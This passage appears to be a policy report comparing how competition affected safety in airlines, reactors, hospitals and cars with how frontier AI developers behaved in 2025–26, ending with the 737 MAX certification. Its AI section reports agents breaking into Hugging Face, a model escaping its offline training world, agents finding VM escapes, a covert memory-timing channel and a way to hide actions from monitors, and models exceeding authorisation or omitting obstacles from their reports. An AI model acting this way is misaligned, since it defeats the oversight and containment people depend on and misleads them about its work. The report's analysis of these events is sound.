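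Flying had been getting safer for decades, however, and deregulation affected every airline at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Rose instead extended the 1955–77 trend beyond 1978. Accident rates stayed close to that line, though slightly above it in 1987–90. Deregulation therefore did not noticeably slow the improvement, but accident rates vary so much from year to year that this method could miss a small effect.

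The causes of accidents suggest that airlines did not skimp on maintenance. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found that accidents starting with an equipment failure fell by 71 per cent between 1970–78 and 1979–85, while all accidents fell by 54 per cent. If airlines had skimped, equipment failures should have caused a growing share of accidents. A study of 42 engines that Rose cites found that airlines left engines longer between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down, so some of the old maintenance may have added cost without improving safety.

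New airlines are harder to judge. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins studied 19 jet airlines that started after deregulation, and put a passenger's risk of death at 1 in 870,000 per flight, against 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. The newcomers' figure is based on only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline, and the other 16 had none. Most researchers who counted all accidents, which are more common than fatal ones, found newcomers no worse. William Evans put their accident rate at just under half that of established airlines, perhaps because the FAA watched them more closely. Inexperience may still matter, since Rose found fewer fatal accidents at airlines that had flown more miles.

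Deregulation also led jet airlines to leave many small towns to commuter airlines, which flew smaller aircraft. The larger commuter airlines had 0.67 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 on the main jet airlines, but an average commuter trip involved fewer take-offs (1.30, compared with 1.59 by jet). The risk per million trips was therefore 0.87 deaths on the commuter airlines and 0.60 on the jets. Driving the same routes killed about two people per million trips. People who switched from jets to commuter airlines therefore faced a somewhat higher risk, while those who gave up driving because flights had become more frequent faced a much lower one.

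The FAA also tightened its safety rules at about the time of deregulation. It required commuter airlines to have better-qualified pilots, more training and more maintenance, and their passenger death rate then fell by more than half. Anyone who looked only at the change in fares and routes could mistake the effect of the new rules for an effect of competition.

### Profits and the cost of a crash

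Competition can also affect safety by reducing profits. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose followed 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs), because the cost of a crash could lower the same year's margin. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or 3.17 instead of 3.42 per million flights.

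The link between profitability and safety was stronger when Rose compared good and bad years at the same airline, so it isn't only because good managers run airlines that are both safe and profitable. The link was clearest at the smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect at the largest. Large airlines may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, or the FAA may inspect them more closely.

These results support the worry about price competition, but the effect of profits was small and the industry as a whole kept getting safer. Rose's estimates imply that accident rates fell by about 7 per cent a year with profits held constant. If competition had cut margins by 5 percentage points, accidents would have risen by about 5 per cent, less than one year's improvement. Rose drew no conclusion for or against deregulation because she had not measured how much it lowered profits.

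A crash also costs the airline money. In the studies that Rose reviewed, an airline's shares fell by about 1.5 per cent in the two days after a fatal crash, an average loss of $12 million in 1990 prices. A crash had almost no effect on bookings before deregulation, but after deregulation the airline seems to have lost 10 to 15 per cent of a month's traffic. This may be because passengers had more alternatives, but the estimate comes from only 13 accidents, and rival airlines gained hardly any of the lost passengers.

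Aircraft makers had a similar experience. In 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10 per cent of its market value in four days and another 10 per cent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. When another DC-10 crashed in Iowa ten years later, the company's shares barely moved. A third of passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it in the first two weeks, but within eight weeks bookings were nearly back to normal. Rose suspected that investors in 1979 were reacting more to the regulator than to the aircraft's damaged reputation, which would mean that some of what looks like market discipline was fear of government action.

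### Reactors sold into competitive markets

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their electricity in competitive markets. All the reactors still needed federal safety licenses. Utilities kept the other half, which gave researchers the comparison group that the airline studies lacked.

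Catherine Hausman used it in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014). She compared changes at the two groups of reactors on four measures:

- Initiating events, which are unplanned emergency shutdowns
- Fires
- Escalated enforcement actions, which the regulator takes over more serious violations
- The radiation doses that workers received

All four fell at the reactors that were sold, relative to the others, although Hausman (2014) warned in a summary for the London School of Economics that the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Earlier research had found that the sales raised electricity generation by 10 percentage points. The improvement is more notable because running the reactors more could have led to more accidents.

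She attributes this to the higher cost of shutdowns for a competitive owner. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers may lose little when a reactor stops, but an independent company loses its sales. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells 24,000 megawatt-hours a day at $40 each, and stopping saves $10 per megawatt-hour in fuel and other costs. Each day of shutdown costs the owner $720,000, and a month costs about $22 million. Good maintenance prevents some of these shutdowns, so it can raise both profits and safety.

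Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai repeated Hausman's analysis in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The claim that competition improved safety is in doubt. Neither side found that competition made safety worse, but an effect too small to detect could still matter for an accident as serious as a meltdown.

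The sales also put new managers in charge, so the studies cannot separate the effects of competition from those of better management. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019), a study of reactors worldwide, found that the effect of such reforms on reliability varied widely by country, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. American reactors outperformed those in some countries that had opened their electricity markets earlier and further.

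A high cost of shutdown can also work against safety, because an owner who loses $720,000 a day has a reason to keep running a reactor that may be unsafe until repairs are convenient. Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear and financial regulation, warned that changes in the electricity industry had created new conflicts between public safety and owners' finances. Hausman thought strict safety regulation was always necessary, because limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Her explanation also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She added that an owner about to close a reactor might skip repairs, since the owner has no future profits to protect.

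### English hospitals with and without fixed prices

The National Health Service in England has tried competition twice. The first time, in 1991, public hospitals began to compete for contracts from local health authorities, which negotiated over price and quality but had very little information about quality. Carol Propper and colleagues found more heart-attack deaths at hospitals that had more rivals within 30 minutes' travel. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) suggests that these hospitals may have shifted resources to things buyers could easily see, such as waiting times. It also reports wide agreement that the financial incentives in the 1990s were weak, which makes it less certain that competition caused the extra deaths.

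The second attempt began in 2006. Patients who needed planned treatment could choose among five hospitals. The government set a fixed price for each procedure, so hospitals earned more by attracting more patients but could not compete on price. The government published waiting times, and later death and infection rates. Family doctors could also advise patients on the choice, because they refer many patients and can see how earlier ones fared.

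Cooper and colleagues compared 30-day death rates for heart-attack patients in areas with several hospitals nearby and areas with few. The average death rate was 13.82 per cent. After the reform, it fell by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year for each standard-deviation increase in competition on their index. That is about three more survivors per 1,000 patients in the first year, and about six in the second if the trend continued.

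Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, reached a similar conclusion from the records of 162 hospitals. Death rates had been higher where hospitals had more rivals, but after the reform they were lower there than elsewhere. Patients in the more competitive areas also had shorter stays, and their treatment cost no more.

Researchers disagree about whether competition caused this. Public health researchers led by Allyson Pollock criticised the studies partly because people having heart attacks don't choose a hospital. Cooper and colleagues had measured heart-attack deaths because a hospital can't improve its death rate for emergencies by attracting healthier patients. They argued that competition for planned operations led to better management throughout the hospital, and cited a study in which better-managed hospitals had fewer heart-attack deaths.

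This is plausible, but other improvements in emergency care could have come first to cities, where hospitals are close together. Cooper and colleagues found no difference in trends before the reform and ran further checks to rule out an effect of city living. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) point out in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* that the risk of death varies among types of the same illness, so differences in the mix of patients can also distort the results.

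Microeconomic Insights' *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* describes a more direct test, a study of heart bypass operations. The study found that after restrictions on patients' choice ended, patients responded more to differences in quality and death rates fell.

American research suggests that the level of a fixed price also matters. Most studies of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, found fewer heart-attack deaths where hospitals faced more competition. One study in the Los Angeles area found more deaths, which it attributed to payments below the cost of treatment. A hospital that loses money on every patient has no financial reason to attract more of them.

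### Crash-test ratings

Car buyers can look up crash-test results, which the US government has published since the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, runs its own tests.

Manufacturers redesign cars to do well in these tests. In 2012 the institute began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars earned one of the top two ratings, and manufacturers soon strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating, but only one protected the passenger as well as the driver. Several manufacturers had improved the side that the institute tested and neglected the other.

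The ratings predict deaths. The institute estimated that drivers of cars with its best side-crash rating were about 70 per cent less likely to die when another vehicle hit their side of the car than drivers of cars with its worst rating. The estimate accounted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight, but it does not show how much of the improvement in safety came from the ratings, since manufacturers also had to meet federal standards and safety technology was advancing.

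Crash-test ratings mostly measure protection for the people inside the car. A heavier car often protects them better but does more damage to whatever it hits. The economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40 to 50 per cent. Harm to outsiders can be rated too, as European ratings do for pedestrians, but buyers have less reason to pay for other people's protection.

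### When competition helped

Competition seems to improve safety most when buyers can see how safe a product or service is, when firms do not compete on price alone, and when a failure quickly costs the firm money. The cases differ in too many ways to prove this, and some do not meet all three conditions.

| Industry | Could buyers see safety? | What firms competed on | How failure cost the firm | What happened to safety |
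|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US airlines after 1978** | Hardly | Fares and service | A brief loss of bookings, higher insurance costs | Improved at about the old rate |
| **US reactors after their sale** | No | The price of electricity | Immediate loss of sales during a shutdown | No clear harm, possibly better |
| **English hospitals in the 1990s** | Hardly | Price and waiting times | Weak financial penalties | More heart-attack deaths where there were more rivals |
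| **English hospitals from 2006** | Partly | Quality, at a fixed price | Lost patients and income | Fewer heart-attack deaths where there were more rivals |
| **Cars with crash-test ratings** | Yes, for occupants | Price, safety and other features | Lost sales after a bad rating | Fewer deaths in better-rated cars |

A public authority kept supervising safety in all these industries, so none of them can show what competition does without a safety regulator. Most frontier AI developers have no such regulator before they release a model. The airlines' record is good evidence against the claim that competition always makes firms careless, but it doesn't show that airlines would have stayed safe without the FAA.

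The hospitals of the 1990s are probably the closest match to frontier AI in what buyers can compare. Health authorities could compare waiting times much more easily than death rates, just as customers can now compare AI models' capability more easily than their safety. Fixing the price of AI would not solve this problem, because developers would compete harder on whatever customers could still compare.

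Better information could help, and some customers could provide it. A company that uses a model for thousands of tasks may notice faults that a single user would miss, much as a family doctor learns from many patients. Ratings could share what these customers learn, but evaluators would have to keep changing their tests, or developers might fix only what the tests measure.

Safety can be profitable for a nuclear reactor's owner even when electricity buyers know nothing about how safe the reactor is, because it earns nothing while it is shut. A dangerous AI model usually keeps earning money until someone discovers the danger and acts on it. The nearest equivalent to a reactor shutdown came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models for about two and a half weeks.

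That episode gave every developer a reason to fear losing sales but no clear way to avoid losing them, because the government had published no standard for models to meet. A nuclear reactor's owner knows in advance what the inspectors will check. If an AI regulator could suspend a model on similarly clear grounds, competition might make developers more careful, because a suspended developer could lose customers to rivals, while a monopolist's customers would have to wait.

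Rose proposed that the FAA use the link between profits and accidents to decide which airlines to inspect more closely. If the same link holds for AI, a regulator should most closely watch smaller developers under financial strain, even if the largest developers have the most capable models.

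## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

Unlike airlines or reactor owners, frontier AI developers have mostly written their own safety rules. Their conduct is therefore a more direct test of how competition affects safety, though the record is short. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their rules to take competitors into account. In 2026, both also stopped some of their work without a court or agency ordering them to.

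### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's safety framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level could make it easier to cause severe harm in existing ways, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could create new ways to cause severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) added that the company "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

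These conditions permit more loosening than they seem to. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of criminals and a careless rival's stop 10 per cent. A criminal who tries both models fails only if both sets of safeguards stop him, which happens 9.9 per cent of the time if they work independently. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards until they stopped only 60 per cent, he would fail 6 per cent of the time. The overall risk would rise by about 4 percentage points, and OpenAI would remain far stricter than its rival. A third developer could then cite OpenAI's looser safeguards to justify loosening its own.

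Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for disinformation under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework lets the company's leaders approve or reject the internal safety group's advice, but OpenAI has promised to publicly announce any use of the clause.

The evidence on shortened testing is thinner. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for checks that had once taken months. The Decoder also mentioned reports of shorter safety reviews. OpenAI was building automated tests at the time to keep up with more frequent releases, so shorter reviews could mean faster testing, less testing, or both.

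### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so Anthropic was acting on a forecast of what its rivals would do.

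Firstpost reported a company statement that blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor cited a company executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic would still delay an extremely capable model in two situations: when it has a significant lead, and when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In the second situation, Anthropic would wait until it matched them. Neither situation covers a close race against one careless rival, where the race models predict the strongest pressure to cut corners.

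Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Some of the planned safeguards might also be impossible for one company, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

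The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote. At first it applied only in an extreme emergency. The second version of the policy widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

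Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively, then came to see it more positively. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally, and was open about a promise it might not have kept. They still thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and feared that other developers would use it as an excuse. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

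The same policy also supplies some of the best evidence for competition. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies copied its filters against questions about biological weapons. No law required them to do either. But Anthropic describes the costs of the safeguards it had already put in place as reasonable, and it gave up the pledge when it expected the next safeguards to be much harder. That fits the reputation model, in which a firm takes care as long as doing so costs less than the protected business is worth.

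### The pauses of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

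OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for the August pause: the breach and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI's framework already called for halting further development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, as Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains. The pause came close to what OpenAI had promised in 2025, which is good evidence that a developer's own framework can affect what it does.

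OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing as the models being monitored. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the breach had probably taken $4 million to $15 million of computing, though nobody outside OpenAI knows the full cost. Work on customer products continued, so the pause did not stop sales.

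OpenAI trained its models without internet access, in an "offline world" of stored web pages. On 20 September another model used a network misconfiguration to reach beyond it. For 11 days OpenAI stopped both training its frontier models and using them internally, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it had teams of its own agents attack the containment. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape from the virtual machines that held them, and a way to signal to one another through the timing of a processor's memory.

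One of those flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on, and it could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI reported it, and Brotli's maintainers released a corrected version. The pause therefore benefited people who had never bought anything from OpenAI.

Outsiders have only partly checked OpenAI's repairs. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this by 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

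In late September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the model's successor came out nearly two months later.

### What prompted the restraint

| Decision | Length | Reason the developer gave | Other likely pressures |
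|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI's own framework, possible lawsuits, government attention |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | A model's escape from its offline world | The risk of a second breach so soon after the first |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | It exceeded its instructions and reported poorly on its work | Customers who would notice both faults |
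| Anthropic's halt to outside hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Security and alignment work | Its own models' break-ins during tests |
| Meta's delay of Muse | Several months | Safety and security | Meta's need for a competitive product |

Engineering need explains most of OpenAI's two pauses. A company that keeps using an insecure sandbox to train models capable of hacking can expect another break-in, and a court would judge the second one more harshly than the first. Customers are the most plausible cause in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent that exceeds its instructions harms the person who gave them. The same cause could explain Meta's delay, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a model was held back for safety or wasn't ready.

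Government pressure is harder to rule out than to prove. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could get two Anthropic models switched off. The letter from more than 1,300 employees shows that staff were restless too. Company announcements rarely mention fear of lawsuits or of the company's own employees, so the stated reasons probably give too much weight to engineering.

OpenAI, a leading developer, paused twice while its rivals carried on, which is evidence against the strongest form of the employees' claim, that no company can slow down alone. But the pauses lasted only 25 days in total, and the first covered only part of its training. In Gan's model of three labs, even the compromise rule delays the end of the race by a year. Nobody has yet seen whether a developer would stay paused long enough for a rival to overtake it.

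### After the pauses

OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October and kept releasing models. GPT-6.1 Terra, which came out that month, reached the Critical level in hacking at half the price of its predecessor, although in OpenAI's tests it was also more likely to stay within its instructions.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In an OpenAI test on recently disclosed browser flaws, it ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, up from 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded with tighter limits on requests for hacking help. It admitted that these would obstruct some honest security researchers and make the new model less useful than the old one for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The company thus gave up something its customers wanted to protect other people. A simple theory of competition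 for buyers would not predict that, but fear of liability or of the government might explain it.

The safety document published with GPT-6.2 is less reassuring in other respects. When reporting on their work, the new models more often left out obstacles they had met, and in early tests they were easier than GPT-6 Astra to talk out of their rules. OpenAI adjusted when the models refuse requests and said it was still investigating the omissions. It had given poor reporting to users as one of its two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The problem may be milder in the new models, but OpenAI decides how much of it is acceptable and could change that decision under pressure. Bloomberg noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

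OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". These include safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Even so, OpenAI had replaced its flagship model in less than three months.

### Whether buyers punished anyone

If customers punish unsafe developers, OpenAI should have lost business after its breach in the summer of 2026. Its valuation is a rough sign of whether it did. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March, and in September Reuters relayed a report that it was seeking about $1.4 trillion. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg, which named no source for the figure, and had put off its stock market listing until 2027. The November valuation was about 11 per cent lower than the September figure but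 still almost 50 per cent higher than before the breach.

These are press reports of private negotiations, and a valuation also reflects growth, competition and investor sentiment, so the fall can't be attributed to safety.

Customers also had few other suppliers that had avoided break-ins. ETV Bharat reported that similar incidents had affected Anthropic and Google. A buyer who leaves one developer over a break-in gains little by moving to another that has had one too, so low customer losses would not prove that buyers are indifferent to break-ins. A fair test would be to count how many customers moved to a comparable developer that had not had one.

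OpenAI seems to think that buyers care about safety. Its launch page for GPT-6 Astra advertised "our most aligned model" and described a new test based on the Hugging Face breach. When given a difficult or impossible task in the test, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is the kind of competition on safety that Zuckerberg predicted. However, OpenAI designed and marked the test itself, and ran the older model without the safeguards that customers would have had.

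Prices fell in the same months. GPT-6.2 Astra costs developers 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra did. Losing customers over safety could explain the cuts, but so could lower costs or cheaper rivals. If the cuts reduced OpenAI's profit on each customer, the company also has less to lose from a bad reputation. Insurers' new exclusions for generative AI don't show a market reaction to the incidents either, because they came before them.

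### Promises and grades

In 2023 leading developers made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting a trained model's files from theft was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

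This method penalizes secrecy as well as neglect, since a company with excellent security gets no credit if it doesn't disclose it. Conversely, OpenAI's own progress report lists strict access controls, attacks by hired testers and rewards for people who find flaws, but such a list doesn't show whether the controls work (OpenAI, 2025).

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on AI, had a panel of outside experts grade eight developers for its AI Safety Index of December 2025. The panel used more than 30 indicators, from risk assessment to the handling of whistleblowers. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five, including Meta and xAI, received a D or slightly lower. No developer scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster.

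The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a university-led project, measures only how much companies disclose, using 100 indicators. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The researchers changed some of the indicators between the two years, so part of the fall may reflect stricter criteria.

Good grades on the Safety Index did not predict good behaviour very well. Of the two top-graded developers, one dropped its pledge to pause within three months, and the other's agents broke into Hugging Face within eight months. Both facts are public partly because those companies disclose more than most. A developer with a D may have had worse incidents that never became public.

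### Restraint with regulation in view

Every frontier developer had strong rivals and faced the prospect of regulation throughout this period, so there is no comparison group without competition or without that prospect. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate governance document to show how its practices fitted California's law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. By August a developer that ignored its own rules therefore risked a penalty, which made the pauses less voluntary than they look.

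Developers also had a political reason to be seen pausing. A pause can help persuade lawmakers that companies can regulate themselves, or that the danger is serious enough to justify a law that binds every developer. Anthropic's policy calls for outside bodies to judge all developers' safety arguments.

The public record also overrepresents restraint. OpenAI announced its own pauses, while the claim that it had cut testing from months to days came from anonymous sources.

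## What certification has achieved for aircraft, reactors and medicines

Makers of airliners, nuclear reactors and medicines have needed a public authority's approval for decades, so there is a long record of what approval prevents, what burdens it imposes and how it fails.

### How an airliner design gets approved

An American manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA before it can sell a new design of airliner. The main steps are:

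1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA settles which rules the design must meet.
2. The manufacturer proposes how to show that it meets each rule, by calculation, ground test or flight test.
3. Its engineers list what could fail and rate how bad each failure would be.
4. They run the tests, and either FAA staff or authorised company staff check the results.
5. FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and a board of FAA specialists decides how much training airline pilots need.
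6. The FAA issues the certificate if the design meets every rule.

The type certificate covers only an aircraft's design. The manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which confirms that it can build aircraft that match the design, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, as the aviation blog View from the Wing explains in *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*.

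The ratings in the third step, from least to most severe, are Minor, Major, Hazardous and Catastrophic, and more severe failures must be rarer. A Major failure may happen at most once in 100,000 flight hours on average. A Catastrophic failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, may happen at most once in a billion flight hours on average.

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion limit comes from the goal that all of an aircraft's systems together cause less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that risk, or one in a billion per hour (10⁻⁷/100 = 10⁻⁹).

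A failure this rare should not happen during the combined working lives of all aircraft of the type, according to the training firm Sofema Aviation Services (2024). That is roughly right. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 450 million hours in total, and a failure as frequent as the limit allows has about a 36 per cent chance of happening at least once.

No manufacturer can fly test aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers measure how often parts fail and combine the results. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent sensors fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 billion. A single sensor would fail 10,000 times more often than the limit of one in a billion allows. Designers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is (Sofema Aviation Services, 2024).

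All of this depends on the rating. If engineers rate a failure as Major when it could bring down the aircraft, they can honestly show that one sensor is enough for that rating.

The FAA also relies on the manufacturer's own staff. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing. Some Boeing employees therefore check designs and aircraft on the FAA's behalf while on Boeing's payroll. They know the aircraft better than an official could, but the problems they find can delay their own employer's schedule.

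### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 per cent. Boeing had been planning a completely new aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for over a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Within months Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, a design the FAA had first certified in 1967. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

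According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the new engines were so large that Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down automatically. MCAS acted on readings from a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two.

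Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as Major because it assumed pilots would respond within seconds. Indonesian investigators later found that assumption wrong, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing had evidence of this by 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assumed a four-second response. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and no rule required it to.

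In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the employees who represented the FAA accepted this. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the added power.

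On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing another 157 people.

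Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) noted that the Indonesian investigators blamed the software, the airline's maintenance, its pilots and the Florida firm that supplied the sensor.

### How a dangerous aircraft met the rules

After the first crash, FAA staff reviewed how the agency had certified MCAS. Their draft found that Boeing had broken no rules. The Transportation Department inspector general's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, reached much the same conclusion. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reported that Boeing and the FAA had followed established procedures, but that the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS and its guidance did not properly cover new technology in old designs.

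The FAA judges a modified aircraft mainly by what has changed. The manufacturer can ask to keep older rules for some parts if meeting the newest ones would be impractical. Boeing did this for the system that warns 737 MAX pilots about faults, and convinced the FAA that a modern one would cost too much. A modern system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both 737 MAX crashes. An international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had followed its procedure for changed aircraft. The procedure worked for separate changes but did not require anyone to analyse how all of them would interact, and Boeing had listed 201 significant changes.

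The inspector general and the international panel support the House report's main findings about the process, although Republicans on the House committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee were about as critical as the House report. They found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again.

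Competition and certification both contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. Competition from Airbus put Boeing in a hurry and gave it a reason to avoid new pilot training, which would have made the MAX less attractive to airlines. But Airbus faced the same competition and got its own aircraft certified without comparable crashes, so competition alone was not enough to cause them. The certification rules also gave Boeing a commercial reason to present new features as old ones, because new features required more tests and training. Since a manufacturer could save money this way, the regulator had to be able to detect it. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

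Boeing's managers misjudged their own interests too. By January 2020 the crashes had cost the company nearly $19 billion, compared with the $7 billion it might have saved by not designing a new aircraft. The prospect of such losses should have made Boeing careful, but it only influences managers who believe a crash is likely.

### The 2020 reform and delegation today

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates checks on critical features, and it now approves the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. This last change addressed a known weakness. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue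 pressure.

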